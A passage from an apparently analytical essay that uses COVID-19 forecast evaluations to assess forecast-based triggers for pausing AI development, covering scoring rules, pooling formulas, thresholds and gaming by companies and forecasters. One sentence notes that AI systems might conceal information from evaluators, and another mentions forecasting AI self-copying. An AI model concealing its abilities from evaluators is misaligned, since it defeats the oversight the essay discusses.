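If 30 people die, the cautious team's median is off by 20, and half of that is 10. Its 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, so the interval score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60, and a quarter of that is 15. Its 90% interval is 70 wide and contains the outcome, which adds 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. The total is 28.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 11.4 deaths. A team that gave only the number 50 would score 20, the size of its error.

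The score is *proper*, which means that a team gets the best result on average by reporting what it believes. A team that narrows its intervals to look confident can expect to lose more on the misses than it gains on the hits.

Other proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 and the other on 80 with a narrower spread, when the true number is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so it ranks the first forecast higher, because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher because it was closer to 190. If the number were hospital beds needed, the second forecast would have left a hospital better prepared. But Bracher and colleagues think the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single misguided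 forecast is very harmful. This would be the case with a catastrophic risk from AI.

### How well the models forecast deaths

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The main comparison covers forecasts for the 50 states one to four weeks ahead, with more than 10,000 from almost every model. The error column below gives each model's weighted interval score relative to the baseline's, adjusted for the difficulty of its forecasts.

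| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst model (epiforecasts-ensemble1) | 3.17 | 87% |

The ensemble came first, with 39% less error than the baseline. Its lead over the best single model was small, but in April 2020 nobody could have known which model would be best. IHME's entry was reasonably accurate, but its intervals, like those of its first curve, were much too narrow. Judging by its name, the worst entry was also an ensemble, so combining forecasts does not guarantee a good one.

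The ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, but it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. An official who has to act every week would probably accept fewer best forecasts in return for more consistent ones.

The top-performing models included some that simulated transmission and some that mostly extended trends. Extra data, such as records of people's movements, did not reliably improve performance. The modellers therefore did not have to agree on a model structure for their combined forecast to be useful, at least up to four weeks ahead.

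Forecasts were less accurate at longer ranges. Those made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. The largest part of the increase came from outcomes that were higher than the teams had allowed for. Accuracy did not clearly decline further between eight and 20 weeks, perhaps because the forecasts had already lost most of their useful information by eight weeks.

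The ensemble was also least reliable when officials most needed it. It predicted too few deaths as waves rose and too many as they fell. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. Its worst week for four-week forecasts was in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 models did better.

### Case forecasts and turning points

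Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because cases rise first. Cases have no equally clear early signal, but a good forecast of them would let officials act sooner. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Of 22 teams' models, 11 beat the baseline at national level and only seven at state level.

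The forecasts did worst when cases were changing fast. Lopez and colleagues used the estimated reproduction number to sort each week in each state into four phases: increasing, peak, decreasing or low point. Teams predicted an increase most often at the peak, when growth was about to end. As cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The last ensemble forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, missed the Omicron surge. Even one week ahead, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval. The CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

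Combining the models could not correct a mistake that most of them shared. The ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state, partly because combining models widened its range, but it was still overconfident. The Hub also tried weighting models by their past performance, which did no better than the simple median. One team, LNQ-ens1, outperformed the ensemble on most measures using a mix of three machine-learning models, which it weighted by hand each week. It stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its method was never tested on the hardest periods.

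*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* gives a harsher assessment. About two-thirds of the case models failed to beat the assumption that cases would stay level, and ensembles were no better than other approaches. This may be partly because the study measured percentage error in the central estimate and left out the ranges, where an ensemble has much of its advantage. Whatever the explanation, a model on a government website gains an authority that its record may not justify, as the study warns.

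### Judging projections by their assumptions

A conditional projection can be inaccurate because the model is wrong or because its assumptions did not hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected projections for three months to a year ahead, had to separate these two causes before it could score any projections. In most rounds, its organisers created four scenarios by choosing two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant, and setting each at two levels. Between four and nine teams projected all four scenarios.

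Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the projections only where the scenario assumptions had roughly held. They first dropped the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unanticipated variant had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and variant properties, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

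In that set, the scenario ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 79% of outcomes, compared with about 40% for a typical individual model. Its error was 39% lower than the naive baseline's for hospital admissions and 58% lower for deaths. The Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which could use newer data, were more accurate, with about half the scenario ensemble's error on deaths. The scenario ensemble identified only 24% of the periods in which the epidemic was growing.

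Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the closest scenario afterwards biases the comparison in favour of the projections, because the four-week forecasters had only one attempt. The selected scenarios also did best in only 57% of comparisons, so the ensemble was sometimes accurate despite wrong assumptions. Where an unexpected variant invalidated the assumptions, it did so after only 22 weeks on average.

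### Comparing decisions instead of totals

Officials choose between policies, and models that predict different death tolls may still rank the same policy best. *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management* (Shea, Runge and colleagues, 2020) proposed a process to inform such choices. Research groups model the same set of policies independently, then meet to examine why their results differ. Each group then revises its models separately, and the organisers combine the revised results for each policy. SPI-M-O's members in Britain also discussed their models, but they were trying to agree on a statement, whereas Shea and colleagues wanted to clear up misunderstandings and keep any real scientific disagreement.

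Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, report a trial from the summer of 2020. Sixteen groups submitted 17 models of an imaginary US county of 100,000 people that had been under a stay-at-home order until 15 May. They projected the next six months under four policies for non-essential workplaces, with schools closed throughout. The combined medians were:

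| Policy for workplaces | Infections | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,500 | 184 |
| Reopen when daily cases fall to 5% of their peak | 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

Between the rounds, an independent facilitator led a discussion of the results, which the organisers kept anonymous so that nobody would defer to a famous group. The groups turned out to have counted closed days from different starting dates, so they disagreed about how long workplaces would be shut in a county that never reopened them.

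The discussion also exposed a faulty trigger. In the first round, workplaces could reopen when cases fell to 1% of their peak, but in several models cases never fell that far, so this policy was the same as keeping them closed. The organisers raised the threshold to 5%. They also had to define the peak so that an official could recognise it at the time, without knowing whether a higher one would follow.

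After the second round, the models still projected very different numbers of infections and deaths. The differences between models were at least as large as the uncertainty within any one of them, and an individual model typically captured less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result. Yet the models generally ranked the four policies in the same order for infections, deaths and peak hospital demand. They agreed less on the chance of another outbreak, which was high under every policy.

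Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings. But longer closures mean fewer infections in almost any model where people infect each other at work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The size of the effect matters when an official has to weigh infections against lost work. The combined models gave an 11% chance that a county with 200 hospital beds would run out if workplaces stayed closed, and a 34% chance if they reopened two weeks after the peak. An official could use those figures, but they depend on the totals that the models disagreed about.

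Deaths in real counties provided a partial check on the combined projection. Among 84 counties of similar size that kept full or partial stay-at-home orders, the median number of deaths was 48. The combined projection had a median of 73, with a 50% interval from 12 to 228. The comparison covers only the strictest policy, and the interval was so wide that the observed median was likely to fall inside it.

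### Three ways to pool probabilities

A forecast trigger may need one probability from several forecasters. The *mean* is the sum of their probabilities divided by the number of forecasters, which for a yes-or-no event is the same as the linear opinion pool. The *median* is the middle probability. The *geometric mean of odds* requires converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and then taking the nth root of the product of all n odds:

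pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. The table shows how the three rules respond when one of three forecasters changes position.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 17% | 10% | 2% |
| 1%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 32% |

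When the lowest forecaster divides their probability by a hundred, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by three-quarters. If anyone gives a probability of exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero too. The median stays the same in all three rows, which protects it from manipulation but also means that a forecaster who has found real evidence of danger may not affect it.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. According to Howerton and colleagues, the linear pool, which averages probabilities, suits models that represent different hypotheses about the world, while averaging quantiles suits models that are imperfect estimates of the same thing. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that if the same new evidence doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds also double, which is not generally true of the linear pool. Much of the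 disagreement over AI is between hypotheses about whether AI research will speed itself up. This is a reason to prefer the linear pool, although it also lets one extreme forecaster raise the result a long way.

None of these rules makes up for forecasters who share the same errors. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* traces the case for averaging to Bates and Granger, who showed that the average of two independent predictions is more accurate than either alone. Suppose that n forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

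n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. If the correlation is 0.2, twenty are equivalent to about four.

Epidemic modellers relied on much the same case counts, and many missed the same turning points. AI forecasters study the same METR charts and read each other's posts. The AI systems on a panel could be even more alike if they learned to forecast from similar text. Using models from different developers, as Abaluck proposes, would not necessarily prevent this.

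### What carries over to AI

Much of the Hub's procedure would work for AI. Forecasters could predict results for the same tests on the same dates, give full ranges and store their forecasts in a public archive. A common format would also let evaluators score the dates that companies estimate under the European Code of Practice. The Scenario Modeling Hub's method would suit AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown. If a government imposed a slowdown, evaluators could score only the period before it.

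AI forecasts would have far fewer outcomes to be scored against than COVID-19 forecasts did. If a hub asked every month for the best index score that each of six developers would reach one, three, six and 12 months later, each forecaster would make 288 forecasts a year, many of which would depend on the same few AI model releases. A typical forecasting model in the evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts had more than 10,000 scored forecasts over a year and a half.

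There would be almost no evidence for scoring forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one assessor puts the risk at 0.1% a month and another at 5%. Each month without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.05 (0.999 ÷ 0.95), so it would take five years without one to favour that estimate by 20 to 1. If the assessors instead disagreed over whether the risk was 0.1% or 1% a year, reaching the same ratio would take about 330 years. A catastrophe in the first month would favour the 5% estimate by 50 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of any use.

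#### ForecastBench

One substitute is to test forecasters on ordinary events, as ForecastBench does. It uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Half of a model's result comes from questions based on datasets and half from questions based on prediction markets.

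The best model in any round may just have been lucky, so Abaluck also tracked the model that earlier rounds would have predicted to be best. That model beat the leading models of 2024 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.013). His comparison with people is less secure because it relies on two older models as a link, and although these were 0.015 apart on average, the largest deviation in a single round was 0.026.

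A good Brier score is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small probabilities well. If the true risk is 0.1% and a forecaster says 5%, the error adds 0.0024 to the average score, about a sixth of the gap between those two older models. Small differences in scores on everyday questions could therefore hide an error by a factor of 50. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors, particularly when a forecaster says 0.1% and the true risk is 5%, but it too can be calculated only once outcomes are known.

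#### Prediction markets

Abaluck suggests giving his AI evaluators the prices from public prediction markets on related questions. AI companies could also run internal markets, which could reveal what employees know about an upcoming model. A market needs enough trading on each contract to be accurate, so the companies could give employees money that they must bet.

Prediction market prices are a poor guide to small risks. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 4 cents. A trader who sees the mistake can bet against the event by paying 96 cents for an expected 99, a return of about 3%. If the market pays no interest and a government bond pays 4%, the trader has no reason to correct the price. Bets on human extinction are also flawed because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

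#### Short-range questions

Precursors to a catastrophe would be closer substitutes. Besides release dates and test scores, Abaluck proposes forecasting security incidents short of disaster, signs that AI systems can copy themselves and keep running without help, and how well a model with a fixed budget can persuade people to do something costly. These questions could be answered often enough to test calibration and identify forecasters who are bad at predicting even common events.

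A forecaster with a good record on other questions may still be unable to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble was reliable on deaths but not on cases, even though the two are closely related. Many models that did well in quiet weeks failed when a wave began. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had excellent general records but underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

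#### Asking about policies

The county experiment suggests that AI forecasters could compare policies instead of estimating one probability of disaster. But they may disagree about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. One forecaster may expect a pause to reduce it, while another expects a pause to give the lead to a less careful developer. The epidemic modellers had no comparable dispute about whether closing workplaces would increase infections.

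A discussion between two rounds of forecasts would still be useful, if only to check that everyone was answering the same question. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' median dates for two nearly equivalent milestones were 69 years apart, and a facilitator could have asked them why.

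## Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers could score COVID-19 forecasts made a few weeks ahead because those forecasts probably had little effect on what happened. A forecast trigger is meant to have a large effect, because a government that restricts AI development after a warning hopes to prevent what the forecasters described. Several governments locked down in 2020 after seeing frightening projections, then recorded far fewer deaths than the worst projections had shown. People still disagree about how much of the difference the lockdowns caused.

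### Why a heeded warning looks wrong

In March 2020 Governor Andrew Cuomo said that New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. On 10 April the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital, and in late May Cuomo said of the projections, "They were all wrong." Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, count New York among the failures. But the state had ordered people to stay at home from 22 March, and we cannot tell from the low number of patients how much of the gap came from that order and how much from bad modelling.

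Report 9's no-action totals were conditional projections, so government action did not make them wrong. A forecast of what will happen, however, can prove wrong because it prompts governments to act. In both cases the public sees a large predicted number followed by a small actual one, and may reasonably suspect exaggeration.

The same defence can also protect a bad model. *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling* notes that it is hard to tell whether a model describes the spread of COVID-19 accurately, because someone can always argue that official measures or voluntary caution changed the outcome. A modeller whose projections are always ten times too high could make this argument every time.

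A mild response is less likely to explain why a forecast was too high. Ioannidis and colleagues cite projections of 3,100 to 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died. Britain gave out antiviral drugs but had no lockdown, so the modellers had probably overestimated how deadly the virus was.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a forecast requires modellers to state its conditions in advance, in enough detail for others to check whether they held. "If current policy continues" is too vague when the result depends on how many people stay at home by choice. Ioannidis and colleagues give the example of a Massachusetts General Hospital model that projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening. Georgia reopened, and 896 people died. The modellers could not say that the state had heeded their warning, but unless the projection specified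 how people would behave, they could still say that Georgians had stayed cautious.

If the conditions a forecast assumed did not hold, a tester can rerun the original model with the actual policies and behaviour, leaving everything else unchanged. The Scenario Modeling Hub's evaluators used a simpler method and scored only the scenarios closest to what happened. Either way, the evidence about behaviour has to come from a separate source, such as phone-location data. If the modellers adjust the behaviour until the model reproduces the recorded deaths, they show only that the model can fit the death data.

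Researchers can test some predictions whatever the government does. Most deaths in the first three weeks of a lockdown come from infections that preceded it, so researchers can use them to check the model's estimate of earlier growth. They can check the model's fatality rate with an antibody survey, which is how they could reject Oxford's lowest rates even though Britain had locked down.

### Sweden's missing 90,000 deaths

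Sweden had no national lockdown in the spring of 2020, so modellers could not use one to explain a missed projection. In April, Peter Kasson and Lynn Kamerlin of Uppsala University and colleagues published a preprint that applied an Imperial-type model to Sweden's 10.09 million residents. They assumed that under Swedish policy, students aged 15 to 22 stayed out of class, people over 70 cut their contacts at work and in the community by 75%, and 90% of people with symptoms stayed at home.

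One model projected 96,000 deaths in Sweden by 1 July 2020 if the country kept its existing policy, with a 95% interval of 52,000 to 183,000. It also projected that patients would need at least 40 times as many intensive care beds as Sweden had before the pandemic. About 5,500 people had died by 1 July, roughly a tenth of the interval's lower limit.

The preprint is inconsistent about the condition attached to its forecast. One passage gives 96,000 deaths as the minimum with no mitigation and estimates that Swedish policy would reduce that by about 15%, to about 82,000.

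Swedish policy stayed much the same, so the projection was wrong even under the conditions it had stated. The team had correctly written that any large errors would soon become evident. In the model, half of susceptible people had caught the virus by 27 April at the latest, 37 days after 21 March. Antibody tests later suggested that only about 11% of people in the Stockholm region had caught it by the end of the first wave.

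#### How much voluntary caution explains

According to Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020), Kasson acknowledged that his team had expected many more deaths and credited voluntary precautions for the difference. The model matched events better once the researchers added those precautions. Kamerlin cited studies of Swedes' movements indicating that at least a third of the population had reduced its exposure.

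*Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020), the journal version of the work, reports that the model came closest to recorded deaths when large parts of the population isolated themselves. This reasoning is partly circular, since the researchers inferred the amount of isolation from the deaths they were trying to explain. The movement studies are better evidence that behaviour changed, but they do not show that it changed by the amount needed to match recorded deaths in the model.

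Official measures also explain some of the gap. The preprint's version of Swedish policy left out the ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, in force since 29 March. The team had also set the model's rate of spread partly from deaths up to 6 April. Because deaths follow infections by three weeks, those deaths reflect infections up to about 16 March, before much of the change in behaviour.

A rival model gives a rough idea of how much of a forecast's error distancing could explain. In *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden*, one of the distancing scenarios closely matched deaths in Stockholm up to the end of May. Across all the scenarios, Swedish deaths by 1 September ranged from 5,000 to 41,000, so in that model distancing reduced deaths about eightfold. The forecast by Kasson and Kamerlin's team was off by a factor of about 17, so an eightfold reduction would leave a factor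 of about two unexplained.

Much of the remaining error probably comes from the fatality rate. For 96,000 people to die in a population of 10 million, the virus would have to kill at least 0.95% of those it infects, but the rival model's rate without any measures was 0.46%. Distancing of all kinds therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the error.

Admission decisions also help explain why Sweden had fewer intensive care patients than predicted. Many Swedes died without entering intensive care, and Kasson believes that hospitals gave low priority to many patients over 80 who could have survived. A model can overestimate the demand for beds because fewer people fall ill than expected or because doctors admit fewer of those who do.

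Voluntary caution is a weaker explanation for the following winter. *COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden* (Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér, 2022) covers autumn 2020 to spring 2021, when the rules were fairly mild and changed little. State-of-the-art models greatly overestimated the spread unless the researchers assumed that social contact kept falling throughout. That fall did not match changes in the rules, public holidays or Google's data on movement. People may have become more careful in ways that phones do not record, such as keeping further apart, but without other evidence, this caution is hard to distinguish from an error in the model.

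#### What a lockdown would have added

The slides for *Quantifying the lockdown effect* compare Sweden with a weighted combination of similar European countries instead of using an epidemic model. They estimate that a lockdown from 18 March to 19 May would have reduced Swedish infections by 45% and deaths by 33%. According to VoxEU, the benefit appeared only after three or four weeks, and the researchers suspect voluntary restraint was the reason. The Uppsala preprint had projected that the strictest measures would cut deaths by about two-thirds, even if they began on 10 April. It was right that stricter measures would save lives but probably overestimated how many.

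Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*, argue that recommendations achieved about as much in Sweden as strict laws did in comparable countries. They worked for the agency that made the recommendations. Kasson and Kamerlin's journal article concludes that Sweden did about as well as countries that imposed strict measures late, but had more deaths than those that imposed them early.

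### The dispute over 3.1 million lives

In June 2020 Seth Flaxman, Samir Bhatt and others at Imperial College London estimated that official measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May. Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, gives their range as 2.8 to 3.5 million. The team worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections and estimated how much the reproduction number had fallen as each measure began. They then ran their model without those falls, and it produced about 3.2 million deaths, according to CORDIS, compared with the 130,000 that had occurred.

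That comparison assumes an extreme epidemic. The 11 countries had about 375 million people, so 3.2 million deaths is 0.85% of the population. If the virus killed 1% of the people it infected, about 85% of the population would have had to catch it by the middle of April without anyone becoming more careful.

Many people would have become more careful without an order. Pawson quotes the team's assumption that the reproduction number changes as "an immediate response to interventions", with no gradual change in behaviour. The model therefore attributes the effect of voluntary precautions to government measures. For Sweden, it estimated that 28,000 people would have died by 4 May without measures, compared with the actual 2,800, a 90% reduction in a country with no lockdown. The 3.1 million is better understood as an estimate of the combined effect of measures and voluntary caution.

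#### Which measures worked?

Flaxman and colleagues also concluded that lockdown had a large effect of its own. Researchers in Sweden tested this by rerunning the published code. The model assumed that each measure worked equally well everywhere, except that the last one introduced in each country could have an additional local effect. With this exception included, the estimated reduction in transmission from banning public events was 71% in Sweden but less than 2% in the other ten countries.

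The researchers then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, and the model attributed most of the reduction in transmission to whichever one they chose. The choice was open to argument, because early versions of the model dated Sweden's ban on public events to 12 March, when the limit was 500 people, and later versions dated it to 29 March, when the limit fell to 50. The critics accepted that the measures had reduced transmission but thought the data could not separate their effects, because governments had introduced them so close together.

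*Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compared two of Imperial's models. Lockdown was the most effective measure in the model based on the dates of measures, but it had little or no benefit in the model based on people's movements, because transmission had already fallen a long way before most lockdowns began. Ioannidis was a prominent critic of lockdowns, but researchers had similar difficulties with American data. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tried three methods and got quite different results. Methods without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effect of official measures, because people were changing their behaviour at the same time.

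More data on deaths could not settle what would have happened without lockdowns, because governments usually acted when cases were rising and could not assign lockdowns at random, as *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* explains. The modellers had disagreed about the future in March 2020 because they lacked data, but a year later they had the data and still disagreed about how much difference the lockdowns had made.

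### How a pause removes the test

A forecast trigger can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose the law pauses AI development whenever forecasters put the risk of disaster over the next year at 10% or more, and the true risk is 15% if work continues and 1% if it stops. Any forecast of 10% or more causes a pause, which lowers the risk to 1%, while any lower forecast allows work to continue, which leaves the risk at 15%, so no published forecast can match the risk that results.

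Abaluck's conditional forecasts solve this problem. His evaluators estimate the risk assuming that current and planned research continues, so the correct answer is 15% whether or not a pause follows. But a pause makes the condition false, and then nobody can score the forecast.

A year without a disaster during a pause is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster puts that year's risk without a pause at 60% and another puts it at 2%. If work continues and nothing happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 2.5 to 1 (0.98 ÷ 0.40). If a pause removes 95% of the risk, both forecasters expect a year without a disaster, and such a year favours the second by only 1.03 to 1. Politicians could still cite it as proof that the warning was alarmist, and the forecasters could claim that the pause had worked.

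The trigger would also distort the forecasters' records, because only low estimates would be tested. Development would continue after a low estimate, but a high one would cause a pause, and no one could observe whether it had been right. An evaluator could therefore build an excellent record on risks of 1% or 2% and be badly wrong whenever it estimated 20%. The rule for ending the pause has the same weakness, because the evaluators who caused the pause would decide whether the risk had fallen, with no new outcomes to check their estimates against.

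Researchers could at least compare Sweden with its neighbours. If every frontier company paused, there would be no such comparison. If only one paused, researchers could compare it with its rivals, but the rivals would be training different models under different safeguards, and they might cause the disaster that the pause was meant to prevent.

Auditors could still examine the paused model. If the forecast assumed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they could test for that ability without releasing the model. This test would be the nearest equivalent to an antibody survey, since it would check one of the forecast's assumptions even if the predicted harm never occurred. It would not help with a forecast about the next model's abilities, because the pause prevents anyone from building that model.

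### How companies could respond

Unlike a virus, an AI company can read the rules and adjust its plans to get around them. Abaluck's example forecast applies only if OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI could avoid that condition by calling the model something else, giving access to thousands of selected customers, or adding the weakest safeguards that satisfied the wording. Someone would have to judge whether a change of plan was real or cosmetic.

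A company that saw its estimate approaching the threshold might also hurry to finish a training run before the pause, so the trigger may briefly increase the activity it is meant to stop. People in Milan reacted similarly on the night of 7 March 2020, when they crowded onto trains out of the city after newspapers published a draft order to lock down Lombardy.

#### Withholding information

A company could also try to hide damaging information from the evaluators. Besides audits and criminal charges, Abaluck suggests large civil penalties and loss of permission to train or release frontier models when wilful concealment seriously impairs oversight.

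The penalties would have to be very large. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion and auditors have a 20% chance of discovering the concealment. A fine deters the company only if it exceeds $50 billion. If the punishment is a suspension instead, it has to last more than five times as long as the pause the company was trying to avoid. Criminal charges may deter executives better, because they would serve any prison sentence themselves, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

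Audits are also better at finding missing records than measurements that nobody made. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to develop or share measures of how far AI is automating their research, because they fear competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, through voluntary commitments or with the government's help. Companies would then find it harder to avoid an awkward result by not measuring it. But a company has less reason to join a voluntary scheme if the results could be used to stop its work, so a regulator would probably have to make the measurements compulsory.

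Sarma and colleagues also recommend testing models on questions that companies cannot see in advance, and replacing some of the questions every month. Secret questions stop a company from training a model on the answers, but the company could still submit a weaker version or present its model's abilities in the least alarming way. AI systems might also conceal information from evaluators.

### Forecasters with legal power

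Forecasters may also change their numbers once those numbers have legal force. Suppose the threshold for a pause is 10%, and a forecaster believes the risk is 9% but thinks a pause would be wise. Reporting 11% would trigger one. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for that exaggeration is only 0.0004 (0.02 squared), and if the pause happens, nobody will score the forecast. A forecaster who believed the risk was 11% but thought a pause would be ruinous could report 9% with the same small expected penalty.

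Ioannidis and colleagues point out that modellers can get the results they want by changing which input values they treat as plausible. This doesn't require lying. In AI forecasting, a modest change in the assumed doubling time or the strength of the research feedback loop could move an estimate across a legal threshold.

Sarma and colleagues say that one limitation of current methods is that forecasts tend to shape what they predict. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that forecasters answer conditional questions about how different policies would change the outcome. Independence removes a company's influence, but an independent forecaster can still have strong views about whether AI development should slow down. Officials would get more useful answers from conditional questions, but they would learn the outcome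 only for the policy they chose.

A regulator could look for shading by checking whether estimates cluster just above or below the threshold. Tax authorities can detect such clustering because they have millions of returns. There are only a handful of evaluators and frontier companies, so the pattern might take years to show up.

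## Setting a trigger when forecasts disagree

Forecasters can skew an estimate to push it across a threshold only after someone has chosen the threshold. Abaluck left that choice for a separate analysis. Weather forecasters have a standard method for choosing a threshold, the *cost-loss rule*, which turns a probability into a yes-or-no decision.

### What probability justifies acting

Suppose protection costs C whether or not a bad event happens, and the event causes a loss of L without protection. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so protection is worth buying when p is greater than C ÷ L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects values of C ÷ L for real decisions. They imply that a council should grit its roads when the chance of ice exceeds about 12.5%, and that a raisin grower should protect a drying crop when the chance of rain exceeds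 about 3%.

A pause in AI development would probably not prevent the whole loss. If it averts a share f, the rule becomes:

act when p > C ÷ (f × L)

Suppose a pause would do 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe would do 40, and the pause would avert half of the catastrophe's harm. The pause is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ (0.5 × 40), or 5%. If the pause averted only a tenth of the harm, this threshold would rise to 25%. If it averted half but the catastrophe would do 400 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. Two officials who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

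Abaluck calls a 10% annual risk of extinction a clear case for action. Under the cost-loss rule, 10% would be the right threshold only if a pause that halved the risk were a twentieth as bad as extinction. Almost anyone who accepts the rule would consider a pause much less bad than that, and so would set a much lower threshold.

The rule has limits that matter more for AI than for icy roads. Richardson notes that it minimises the average expense over many decisions and assumes that the user doesn't mind risk. A council decides whether to grit the roads every winter night, but a government might decide about an AI catastrophe only once, and a cautious government would act at a probability below the calculated threshold. The rule also needs calibrated forecasts, and nobody can yet show that forecasts of AI catastrophes are calibrated.

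*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Someone still has to estimate how much risk each capability brings, but they can do it once, before a particular product is at stake. The paper considers regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable.

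### How the pooling rule makes policy

Suppose a government has set a 5% probability of catastrophe as its threshold for pausing AI development, and three forecasters put the probability at 0.5%, 3% and 20%. The mean is 7.8%, so the government pauses development if it uses the mean. It does not pause if it uses the median, which is 3%, or the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 3.3%. Because the choice of formula decides the policy, the legislature should set the formula before the forecasts arrive. Otherwise officials can choose whichever formula supports what they already want, much as the White House chose among epidemic models in 2020.

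On a panel of three, the mean lets any forecaster above 15% trigger a pause alone, even if the other two say zero.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) describe a different formula for forecasters who started from the same probability and then each found separate evidence. The correct method in that case is to multiply their odds and divide the product by the starting odds once for every forecaster after the first.

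For the three forecasts above, this method gives a combined probability of 28% if everyone started from 1%. That is higher than any single forecast, because two of the three forecasters have found evidence of danger. If everyone started from 5%, the combined probability is 1.4%, because two have found evidence of safety. But AI forecasters mostly share the same evidence, so multiplying their odds would count much of it several times.

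Tammet and colleagues also find that different pooling rules often lead to the same decision when the threshold is 50%. A regulator who tested the rules by counting correct yes-or-no answers at 50% could therefore miss differences that matter at a threshold of 5%.

### Any model or most models

A law could count votes instead of pooling probabilities. Under an *any-model rule*, the government acts if at least one model gives a warning. Under a majority rule, it acts if most do. For five independent models that each give a false alarm 10% of the time, the false alarm rates are:

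any model: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

three or more of five: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

The majority rule looks much better only if missed warnings are ignored. The table assumes that each model also misses 30% of real dangers. In the "half shared" columns, all five models respond identically half of the time and independently the other half. Tammet and colleagues use this mixture for two models, and the table extends it to five.

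| Warnings needed | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared | Missed dangers, independent | Missed dangers, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 25% | 0.2% | 15% |
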